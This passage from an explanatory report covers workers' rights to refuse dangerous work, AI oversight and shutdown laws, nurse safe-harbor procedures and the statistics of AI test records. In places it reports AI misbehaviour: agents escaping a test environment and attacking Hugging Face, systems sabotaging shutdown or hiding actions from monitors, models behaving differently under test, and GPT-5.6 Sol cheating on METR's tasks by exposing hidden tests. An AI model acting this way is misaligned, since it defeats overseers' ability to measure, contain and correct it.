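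She would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was serious and imminent. The chef could point to a particular batch of chicken, but she can point only to the fact that nobody has run a test. Her case would be much stronger if she had seen an agent probing the network in an earlier run, or if the new agents had access to hospital systems. If the worst likely result is that another company loses data, a tribunal might well doubt that this counts as "danger", since the section is about health and safety.

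"Appropriate steps" could cover more than a personal refusal, and might in principle include halting a run that had already started. That would go well beyond what the Supreme Court allowed in *Whirlpool*. Tribunals judge whether the steps were appropriate in light of all the circumstances, including what the worker knew and the facilities and advice available at the time. An engineer who shut everything down without calling a nearby security team would therefore be taking a considerable risk. The employer also has a defence if her action was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have treated her the same way.

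### A refusal in Canada, step by step

Canada's refusal rights grew out of a strike by uranium miners at Elliot Lake, Ontario. In April 1974, the miners walked out for fourteen days without their union's authorisation because they were alarmed by how many of them had lung cancer and silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in dust. Ontario's premier then asked James Ham, an engineer and university administrator, to lead a royal commission on mine safety. One of the 117 recommendations in its 1976 report was that workers should be able to object to a task and have more senior managers hear the objection while an auditor observed, which is closer to escalation than to refusal alone. Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act followed in 1979, and Ham's ideas spread through Canadian safety law.

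The federal version is in section 128 of the Government of Canada's *Canada Labour Code* (1985). An employee may refuse to use a machine, work in a place or perform an activity if they have reasonable cause to believe that it is a danger to them. For a machine or an activity, danger to another employee also counts. PSAC's *Right to refuse dangerous work*, a guide from a public service union, quotes the Code's definition of danger, which covers anything likely enough to pose "an imminent or serious threat" to a person's life or health before someone can put it right. A refusal then goes through these steps:

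1. The employee reports the refusal to the employer without delay. If a union contract has its own procedure, the employee must choose between that and the Code.
2. The employer investigates immediately, with the employee present, and writes a report. If the employer agrees that there is a danger, it must act at once to protect employees.
3. If the dispute continues, the employee can keep refusing and must report to the workplace safety committee or the health and safety representative. Two committee members, one from each side, investigate in the employee's presence and report in writing. Where there is a representative instead, they investigate together with someone the employer chooses.
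4. The employer decides that there is a danger, that there is one but an exception applies, or that there is none.
5. If the employee disagrees and still refuses, the employer must inform the Head of Compliance and Enforcement, a federal official, and hand over the reports.
6. The Head investigates, unless the matter is trivial, frivolous or in bad faith, or belongs under another procedure. If the Head declines to investigate, the right to refuse ends.
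7. If the Head finds a danger, the employee may refuse until the employer has complied with the Head's directions. If not, the employee must go back to the task but has ten days to appeal to the Canada Industrial Relations Board.

While the Head investigates, the employer may give the task to another worker only if that person is qualified and, as far as the employer can reasonably judge, will not be in danger. The employer must also tell them about the refusal and the reasons for it. This Canadian requirement is well worth copying, because under California's refinery rule a refusal may leave no trace.

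The Code also protects pay. Unless a union contract provides otherwise, employees affected by the stoppage receive their wages until work resumes or the shift ends, although the employer may give them reasonable alternative work. The employer can later reclaim these wages only from employees who knew when they refused that nothing justified it.

Employees may not refuse work if refusing would directly endanger another person's life, health or safety. For example, an air traffic controller who thought her console might give her an electric shock could hardly leave it while aircraft were on approach. Employees also may not refuse because of a danger that is a normal part of the job. On a ship or aircraft in operation, the person in charge decides whether the employee may stop work.

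The exception would rarely apply to the engineer, because not starting a test normally endangers nobody. It could apply to a colleague watching agents that are already running, if they would continue unsupervised after he left. The safest course may be for him to halt the agents first, but section 128 does not give him that authority.

The exception also makes the Code oddly lopsided, because danger to any other person can defeat a refusal that only danger to employees can justify. The engineer therefore has no right to refuse under section 128, even if she is certain the agents will escape.

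The federal Code might not cover her anyway, since it applies only to work within Parliament's authority, and most private companies come under provincial law. Provincial rules differ, and Alberta's would suit her better because they also cover danger to other people (HR Insider, *Work Refusals*).

### How often officials uphold refusals

When a Canadian parliamentary committee discussed a change to the federal definition of danger, a witness involved in investigating refusals said that more than 80% of decisions on them had been findings of "no danger". The witness stressed that this did not make those refusals illegitimate, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Officials see only the disputes that remain after an employer and a safety committee have looked at them, and the clearest cases of danger have usually been settled by then. The 80% figure is therefore a poor measure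 of how often workers are right to refuse.

Ontario's labour ministry denied 277 of 278 work refusals over COVID-19 between March and June 2020, according to provincial figures cited in a law firm's article, *Majority of Canadians’ Work Refusal Claims Being Denied Amid COVID-19*. The workers had good reason to worry, but the effects of the new disease were still poorly understood and the province wanted evidence of danger in their own workplaces. Operators who object to a new AI system may well face the same difficulty.

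Canadian HR Reporter's *Work refusals for immediate danger only* describes correctional officers who refused to work after a new policy reduced the number of managers on duty, because they expected slower responses to emergencies. A federal tribunal dismissed their appeal, citing the lack of past incidents and the employer's plan to reduce the risk. It also said that refusals were not a way to contest staffing policy. A new AI system has no recorded incidents, so an employer could use that lack of incidents against almost any operator who objects early.

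The procedure can also be slow. In *Juzda v. Attorney General of Canada* (2025), the Federal Court reviewed a November 2023 ruling that a work refusal made that March was frivolous. Officials had taken eight months to decide that the refusal needed no further investigation, and most test runs of AI agents would finish in far less time.

### Three standards of proof

The laws differ in how sure a worker has to be. Under section 7, an honest concern is enough if colleagues share it. OSHA's regulation and the British Act require a reasonable belief, so the worker can be wrong as long as a sensible person with the same information could have believed the same thing. *Gateway Coal* requires objective evidence of the danger itself.

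| Law | What the worker must have | Whose danger or interests count | The engineer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | An honest concern, shared with colleagues | Employees' own interests | Doubtful, unless a group objects to its own working conditions |
| US: OSHA regulation | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury | The worker's own | Unprotected |
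| US: section 502, when the union has agreed not to strike | Objective evidence of abnormal danger | Workers at that workplace | Unprotected |
| UK: sections 44 and 100 | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger | The worker's and "other persons'" | Possibly protected, if there are signs that the agents could escape and injure people |
| Canada: section 128 | Reasonable cause to begin; an official finding of danger to continue to the end | The worker's and other employees' | Unprotected |

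When nobody knows a system's capabilities well, a standard that requires objective evidence is the hardest to meet, because the evidence would have to come from tests that nobody has run. An honest-belief standard avoids this problem but protects people whose fears are baseless. Reasonable belief looks like the best compromise, though it can be unclear which beliefs are reasonable. Sensible people could agree that the screen at the Whirlpool factory was dangerous, but experts who have studied the engineer's agents for months might still disagree about whether the agents could escape.

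The Canadian procedure partly solves this by requiring more evidence as the refusal continues. A worker needs only to be honest to keep their pay, needs reasonable cause to begin refusing, and can continue indefinitely only if an official finds a danger. An AI company could adopt the same sequence for its own staff and add danger to outsiders as a ground for refusal.

It would also need to change what the worker must reasonably believe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar change for people who disclose risks in her hypothetical government AI project. Existing law requires contractors to have evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", and she would broaden this to include a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The equivalent for a refusal would be a reasonable belief that nobody has shown the run to be safe enough to start. The engineer could prove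 that from the test records, without predicting what the agents will do.

None of these statutes prevents an employer from promising more than the law requires, and the union contract at the Gateway mine did promise more. It set up a safety committee of miners, and if the committee believed there was an immediate danger and recommended clearing an area, the company had to comply. Members who acted arbitrarily could lose their seats, but the company had to clear the area first. The committee therefore had the authority to stop work, which neither OSHA's regulation nor section 128 provides. In 1971, instead of using the committee, the miners voted at a union meeting and walked out. The court of appeals apparently thought the vote was close enough to the committee's procedure, but the U.S. Supreme Court doubted it. Only the threat of losing their seats deterred committee members from stopping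 work unreasonably, and a vote that bypassed the committee removed that deterrent.

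## What AI law says about overriding, suspending and reporting

Unlike most laws on refusing dangerous work, laws written for AI are usually meant to protect patients, customers and the public. They put duties on the companies that make or use a system, and give operators very few rights they could enforce themselves. Some require companies to let operators override or stop a system, and others protect people who report a danger, but hardly any protect someone who refuses a task.

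### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. For the nurse's infection alert, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. The nurse is neither, though the hospital may assign him to oversee the alert.

Article 14(4) puts a duty on the provider, which must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The last four are set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*:

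- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A provider meets the last requirement by building a working button. If a hospital then disciplines a nurse for pressing it, the provider has done nothing wrong. Perez adds that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how a system reaches one.

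Under Article 26(2), as published in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer (here, the hospital) must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This duty comes closest to a right for operators. If the hospital makes a surgical nurse responsible for cardiac alerts that he has never learned to read, it breaks the rule, whether or not he objects. But regulators enforce the rule, and nothing in the article lets the nurse demand the training or refuse the shift. Article 26(3) also preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own staff. The nurse could try arguing in a labour court that an employer who punishes people for using their authority has not given them the authority the article requires. No court has been able to decide this because the duty doesn't apply yet.

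If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and promptly inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. This threshold is much lower than the one in *Gateway Coal*, and the danger can be to anybody.

The duty to suspend concerns a system that the deployer uses according to its instructions, as Article 26(1) already requires. If the instructions say "adults only" and the hospital runs the alert on children, the nurse can point to the instructions without having to show any risk. If the instructions don't mention children, someone needs a reason to think the alert is unsafe for them.

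The nurse will often have that reason before the hospital's managers do, and Article 26 has no rule on when his knowledge counts as the hospital's. He would do well to put his concern in writing to whoever is in charge of the system, since the hospital could then hardly claim it had no reason to suspect a risk. But the duty to suspend is the hospital's, and it doesn't authorise him to switch off the alert for the whole ward.

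Perez criticises the Act for specifying the order in which companies must inform one another but not the order in which they must act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The duties can also fall on the wrong company. If a hospital group substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, the group becomes the provider. The company that trained the underlying model may still be running it, but it then owes the group only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access.

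### Which operators the Act covers, and from when

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. These include systems for employment, education and credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 26(2), as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

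The four operators fare very differently:

- The nurse will probably have to wait until August 2028, because software that warns of infections is usually a medical device.
- The insurance reviewer may come under the Act in December 2027 if her employer decides on benefits for a public authority. The Act also lists risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but a private insurer's prediction of how long a patient needs a nursing home doesn't fit that description well.
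- The safety driver gets nothing from Articles 14 and 26, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.
- The engineer gets nothing from them either while she tests agents in the laboratory before release, because the Act excludes that kind of testing.

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start generally come under the Act only after a significant change in design, though systems meant for public authorities have their own deadline. A private hospital could therefore keep using an alert from 2026 for years without being bound by Article 26 in its use, even if the alert has become less accurate since its last test.

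### American laws on overriding an algorithm

The United States has no general law like Article 14. States legislate for one sector at a time. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Khan (2026) sorts these state laws by how much they leave to the worker. The weakest require only that a human take some part. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, requires "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Khan warns that even a cursory review can let a business escape other duties, such as telling people that it used AI.

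Health insurance laws go further. A law Washington passed in 2026 requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a health care benefit. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, lets only a physician or another licensed professional decide whether care is medically necessary, and that person must be competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case. A California reviewer whose patient has two rare conditions outside her training would therefore have a legal reason to decline the case, though the statute regulates the insurer and doesn't mention refusals by its staff.

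A 2025 Texas law that Perez quotes removes the need to override by barring firms that review claims from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". The word "partly" could help the insurance reviewer a great deal. Her employer could say that she makes the decision and the software only predicts a date, but if the employer expects her to stick to that date, the software is arguably making part of the decision.

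Explicit rights to override an algorithm have mostly failed to become law. In August 2026, Khan's examples were all either still bills or provisions from drafts that lawmakers later changed. The federal Right to Override Act, introduced in 2025, would let health care workers override a clinical system whenever they judge that doing so is best for the patient. California's AB 2575 would address the problem Elish describes by protecting health care workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another California bill, SB 1011, would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version would also have banned performance measures that push workers to accept the model's recommendations. A ban like that could well help the insurance reviewer more than the right itself, because she may be free on paper to depart from the predicted date but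 still be penalized under a performance target for doing so.

### The human who corroborates under SB 947

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers who use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on such a system. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person, perhaps someone in human resources, is the operator in this case.

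The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lets the reviewer use the data that went into the output, or other relevant information such as personnel files, peer reviews and interviews. A June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier, stricter version that required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information.

The change matters when the data are wrong. At the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, the tool gave false scores because database queries returned zeros for families who did have records. An employer's system could make the same mistake with attendance records and recommend firing someone for never turning up. A reviewer who checked the recommendation against those records would find the same zeros and confirm it. An independent investigation would probably have included asking the worker's supervisor.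 The final law allows the reviewer to do this but does not require it. It also does not require the reviewer to have any training, competence or authority, all of which the EU's Article 26(2) would demand of an overseer.

In another respect, SB 947 gives its reviewer more power than the EU gives an overseer. If the reviewer concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision. A manager can't overrule that conclusion but may still be able to dismiss the worker on other evidence.

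An employer could try to avoid such conclusions by choosing a compliant reviewer or punishing a stubborn one. SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it or help to enforce it "in any manner". A reviewer who rejects an output could argue that she is helping to enforce the law, but it seems meant mainly to protect the workers facing discipline, and it never mentions the reviewer's job. She couldn't sue under it anyway, because lawmakers removed workers' right to do so, as the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. That leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

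### Who can order a stop

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. He counted a provision if it lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires the system to be designed so that it can be halted. He left out measures that only cut off an individual user.

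| Instrument | Who may or must act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The overseer can interrupt; the deployer must suspend use; authorities can restrict or withdraw a system from the market | For the deployer, a reason to consider that there may be a risk |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
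| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | A finding that the company broke its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall; agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; for regulators, refusal to correct it or serious circumstances |
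| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators can order a stop | A major security threat; for regulators, refusal to correct |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a licence within 96 hours; the licensee must stop using the system | A licensee disables the disclosure that content came from AI |

Only the EU Act and the Korean and Vietnamese laws that cover emergencies and serious incidents provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others act on a service or its use. According to Perez, the EU Act is the only one of the seven that gives the person overseeing a system any part in stopping it. The other laws leave the decision to ministers, regulators and companies, so an operator who sees the danger first would have to persuade one of them.

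The survey probably understates how much law affects operators, because Perez excluded rules for particular activities. The forty don't include the Texas insurance law, for example, or a Texas rule requiring the state to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict a driverless vehicle's authorisation when the vehicle isn't in safe operating condition. Perez also doesn't claim his list is complete.

No American law in the survey lets an official stop a running AI system because it is dangerous. The closest is a pending bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop a model from producing output, cut off users or shut the system down. The Secretary would act through the director of the agency responsible for cybersecurity, after consulting the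 Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering them to others. The Secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended behaviour. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and disobedience could cost up to $20 million a day.

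Operators barely feature in the bill. A company under an order would have to notify the system's operators and users, as far as practicable, but the bill gives the engineer no way to request an order and no power to halt anything herself. It also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The engineer's work is nearly all testing, so the bill would give her little help in the work where she most needs it.

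### Who is protected for reporting, and for refusing

Suppose the engineer tells California's attorney general that the laboratory is about to start several hundred agents without checking whether they can escape. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, bars the developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees for such a report. It also protects reports to a manager with authority over the employee or to another covered employee with authority to investigate.

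SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests whether agents can break out should qualify. A colleague who measures how well the same agents answer customers' questions probably doesn't, even if he is the first to notice strange network traffic. A freelance tester isn't covered because he isn't an employee, and someone who works for an outside evaluation firm probably isn't covered either.

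The engineer must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the worst she expects is an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, she may not meet the second condition.

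Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. This is better than a channel where reports go unread, but it falls short of escalation because nobody has to decide whether to delay the run. SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but as Perez notes, that duty doesn't give anyone the authority to interrupt the model.

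A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger" from AI even if the company had broken no law. The last provision matters because many things that might worry an evaluation engineer are legal.

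The AI Act extends the protections of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, including freelancers, subcontractors' staff and former employees. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report suspected breaches to the EU's AI Office, which has set up tools for this, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*.

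But the report has to concern a breach, and a hospital can't breach the high-risk duties until they apply. A nurse who reports today that nobody on his ward can judge the alerts would need to find another law that the hospital is breaking. The engineer may be better placed, because the Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models already apply, including the duty to manage systemic risks from the most capable models.

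| | Evaluation engineer | Contractor | Refusing a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected if safety risks are part of the job | Probably unprotected | Unprotected |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protected when reporting a suspected breach of law | Generally unprotected | Protected if the task would break the law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Would be protected | Would be protected | Would be unprotected |
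| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Protected when reporting a breach | Protected when reporting a breach | Unprotected |

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is the only one of the four that protects refusal. An employer may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in something that would violate a state or federal law. Starting an untested run isn't illegal in itself, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models, and to comply with it. If the laboratory has committed in its framework to a containment test before runs like this one, starting without the test would violate SB 53, and section 1102.5 would probably protect the engineer's refusal.

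However, she would have to prove that the activity she refused to take part in would have broken the law. A California appeal court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that an employee who refuses must show this, whereas someone who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe it. Her protection would therefore depend on how precisely the laboratory had written its framework. If it had promised to test containment before every run, she could prove her case from the test log, but a promise to "take appropriate precautions" would leave her arguing about what was appropriate.

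## Writing down the limits of the operator and of the system

Most workplace limits are much vaguer than a promise to test containment before every run. A tired operator and a manager in a hurry can easily draw opposite conclusions from rules like "only competent staff may oversee the system" or "use the system only for tasks it handles reliably."

A limit is checkable if two people who disagree about the danger can still agree on whether someone has crossed it. An operator's limits can be defined by training and recent practice, and a system's limits by the tests it has been through. Nurses have a well-developed procedure for saying that a task is beyond them, and engineers of automated vehicles have a good format for recording what a system should be able to handle.

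### What a nurse puts in writing

In Texas, a nurse who believes an assignment would violate their duty to a patient can invoke "safe harbor". The nurse asks a committee of colleagues to rule on the assignment, and the law protects the nurse from punishment for asking. Registered nurses have had this option since 1997, and every employer with at least eight nurses must have a committee.

Take the surgical nurse whose hospital sends him to the cardiac unit for a night. He must invoke safe harbor before he starts the work, normally by giving his supervisor a short note. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*, the note must include:

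- his name and signature
- the date, time and place
- the name of the person who gave him the assignment
- a brief reason for the request
- an account of any attempt he and the supervisor made to solve the problem.

If a patient needs him at once, he can make the request aloud. The supervisor must then write it down, and both must sign. He also has to write a full account before he goes home.

He might explain, "I have had no training in reading heart rhythms, so I can't tell whether the algorithm's alerts are right." The hospital can check its training records to see whether he had that training, and he doesn't need to show that any alert is wrong.

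A nurse who has invoked safe harbor may usually do the work while the committee considers the request. The main exceptions are illegal or unprofessional conduct and work beyond the nurse's scope. The Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020) defines work beyond a nurse's scope as work that the nurse lacks the basic knowledge, skills and abilities to perform at a "minimally competent level", which would expose patients to an unjustifiable risk. A nurse can therefore record a worry about a heavy assignment and carry on, but must refuse work that he or she lacks the basic competence to do.

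People can still disagree about what "minimally competent" means. An employer can reduce that disagreement by listing the tasks each operator may do alone, the training each task requires, and how recently the operator must have done it. One nurse who answered a survey in New Mexico reported on a patient who needed continuous dialysis and a special bed that turns patients over. The nurse had attended training on the bed but had never cared for anyone in one, and hadn't managed continuous dialysis in the previous six months. A record that said only "training completed" would have made this nurse look better qualified than they were.

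### What happens to the request

The committee must reach a finding within 14 days of the request. Under the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020), nobody with power over the nurse's employment may sit on the committee, and the person who gave the assignment may appear only as a witness. The nurse can attend, ask questions and make a statement. The chief nurse then has 48 hours to tell the nurse the committee's finding and whether they agree with it, and must record the reasons for any disagreement.

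A finding that arrives two weeks later can establish whether the nurse was right, and it may lead the hospital to change later assignments, but it comes too late to help the patients on the cardiac unit that night. Any help for them has to come from the conversation with the supervisor.

The protection depends on good faith, which the Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) defines as having a reasonable factual or legal basis. While the review is pending, the Board may not discipline the nurse for doing the work. That protection ends 48 hours after the nurse learns of the finding, but the ban on employer retaliation doesn't expire. Under the Texas Occupations Code's *Retaliatory Action*, a nurse who suffers retaliation can recover at least $5,000. A nurse who loses their job can also claim lost wages, plus either reinstatement or three months' pay.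 If the employer punishes the nurse within 60 days of a valid request, the court presumes the request was the reason unless the employer shows otherwise.

Nurses who refuse the work take a greater risk than those who ask for a review and carry on working. The employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining a nurse for refusing, but a finding in the nurse's favour doesn't bind a chief nurse who believes in good faith that it is wrong. The Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct* separately protects nurses who refuse to break nursing rules, as long as they give that reason at the time. They can lose this protection if the committee later finds the work would not have broken any rule.

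This arrangement makes sense when an understaffed ward is still better for patients than an empty one. It works badly for the engineer, because if she objects to an untested run of agents and then starts it under protest, her objection will be on file but the agents may already have escaped.

Nurses elsewhere often use a union form called an "assignment despite objection". The nurse first objects aloud to a supervisor. If that doesn't solve the problem, the nurse completes the form and does the work under protest. *Assignment Despite Objection*, from UPTE, a union at the University of California, states that filing the form is not a refusal and that staff should do the work unless it would violate licensing law or professional standards.

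National Nurses United's *A Nurses’ Guide to Filling Out an Assignment Despite Objection (ADO) Form* tells nurses to send copies to the supervisor, the union and a committee that looks for patterns in unsafe assignments. Management should reply in writing within a week, or explain that it needs longer. The union tells nurses that the form shifts responsibility back to management, but a court or licensing board wouldn't have to agree. The form's main advantage may be that repeated objections reveal a pattern. If ten nurses object to the same alert in a month, the committee has something to investigate, even if they all went on working.

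The 2025 version of National Nurses United's *Assignment Despite Objection* form has one box for missing training or competence and another for technology that interferes with a nurse's judgment or "does not work as intended". These come close to the two grounds on which an AI operator might object, the operator's own limits and the system's. But an alert can work as its maker intended even if nobody has tested it on patients like the nurse's own. A form for AI operators should therefore have another box, with wording such as "I can't find evidence that the system works for this task".

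There is little evidence on how often nurses use these procedures. New Mexico has a safe harbor law too, and *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later* collected 463 responses there. Just over half of respondents knew about the law. About 21% said they or a colleague had been in a situation that justified using it, but only 8% said they or a colleague had used it. Any nurse in the state could answer, so the respondents may not be typical of nurses there, and many comments concern staff shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic.

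Some of the comments describe problems that better design could prevent. One nurse wrote that staff had to invoke safe harbor before hearing the handover report on their patients, so they couldn't yet know whether the assignment was safe. Another said the online system for making requests was down. Texas partly avoids the timing problem by allowing a new request whenever a change in the assignment makes harm more likely. For AI operators, a software update during a shift should count as such a change.

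### Recording what a system has been tested on

Engineers of automated vehicles write down the conditions for which they designed a driving system, such as the types of road, the speeds, the weather and the time of day. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, calls these conditions the operational design domain. The first UN regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, confined these systems to conditions that a driver can check from the driver's seat: roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, and speeds of up to 60 km/h.

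An operational design domain describes what the designers intended, and the evidence may cover much less. A company could design a car for rain but test it on only three wet afternoons. The safety driver needs to know the tested range, so the record should describe the tests as well as the design. For his car, it would include:

- the task, such as carrying passengers between two fixed stops
- the conditions, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds of up to 50 km/h
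- the version of the software, the sensors and the map
- the tools and permissions, meaning what the car can do without asking, such as choosing a new route
- the error rate, with the number of trials, what counted as a failure and who checked
- the changes that void the evidence, such as a software update or a new camera.

Tools and permissions matter even more for the engineer's agents. An agent that can edit files in one folder is far more dangerous if it also has a web browser and a password to the company's servers, even if the model and the task stay the same. The version also needs to include the agent's written instructions. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI models can do, believes the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats on it.

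Vehicle engineers know from long experience of road accidents that darkness, snow and speed matter. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents, so their tested range will probably leave out something important. The safest default is to record what the testers varied and treat everything else as untested. This default alone could justify an objection to almost anything, so it is paired with the list of changes that automatically void the evidence. An operator who notices some other difference can escalate it to someone who knows whether it matters.

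### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose the engineer's agents complete 60 test runs and none tries to leave the test environment. A system with a fairly high failure rate can produce that result by chance, so it doesn't justify recording a "0% failure rate".

If the system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

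(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 60 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 5%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. The laboratory would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and how often people will use the system. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of at least one failure in the next 300 uses would be about 95%.

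One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers may want to fix the fault and start counting again, which is reasonable if they repeat the whole set of tests on the repaired version. Restarting the count without changing the system is misleading, because a team that does this after every failure will eventually get a clean record. For example, a system that fails 5% of the time will complete 60 runs in a row without failure on about one attempt in twenty. The record should therefore include every run, even those before a restart.

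The runs also have to be independent. If testers run ten tasks thirty times each, they get 300 results, but the agents may behave in much the same way on every run of the same task. In the worst case, the 300 results provide only as much evidence as ten independent runs, which could not rule out a failure rate of about 26%. Several hundred agents working together in one run don't count as several hundred independent trials either, especially if they can exchange messages.

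Reviewers may also miss failures and record those runs as clean. If they catch a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if they catch half, they can report 300 clean runs from a system that fails 2% of the time. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures and counting how many the reviewers find, although planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

The bound doesn't apply to a different task, because the test runs have to be a fair sample of the work the system will do. Three hundred trips without a failure on dry roads are little evidence of how safely the system drives in snow. The bound also applies only to the version that the company tested. A new version may well be safer, and engineers may have good reasons to think so, but those reasons come from their knowledge of what changed, not from the old test runs.

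The hardest case is a system that behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. More testing doesn't help, because 30,000 clean runs would only give a more precise estimate of how the system behaves in tests. A simple risk score can't detect a test, though the staff who use it might check its output more carefully during a trial than they would a year later. An employer can partly address the problem by checking a random sample of the system's ordinary work, but the employer then has to start using the system before having that evidence.

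### Measurements that depend on how testers score cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain measurements of a leading model can be. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

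GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's results varied greatly depending on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
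|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle one is so uncertain because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its estimates were rough even without this problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

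METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A record of a system's tests should therefore name who ran them, who supplied the data and who could block publication.

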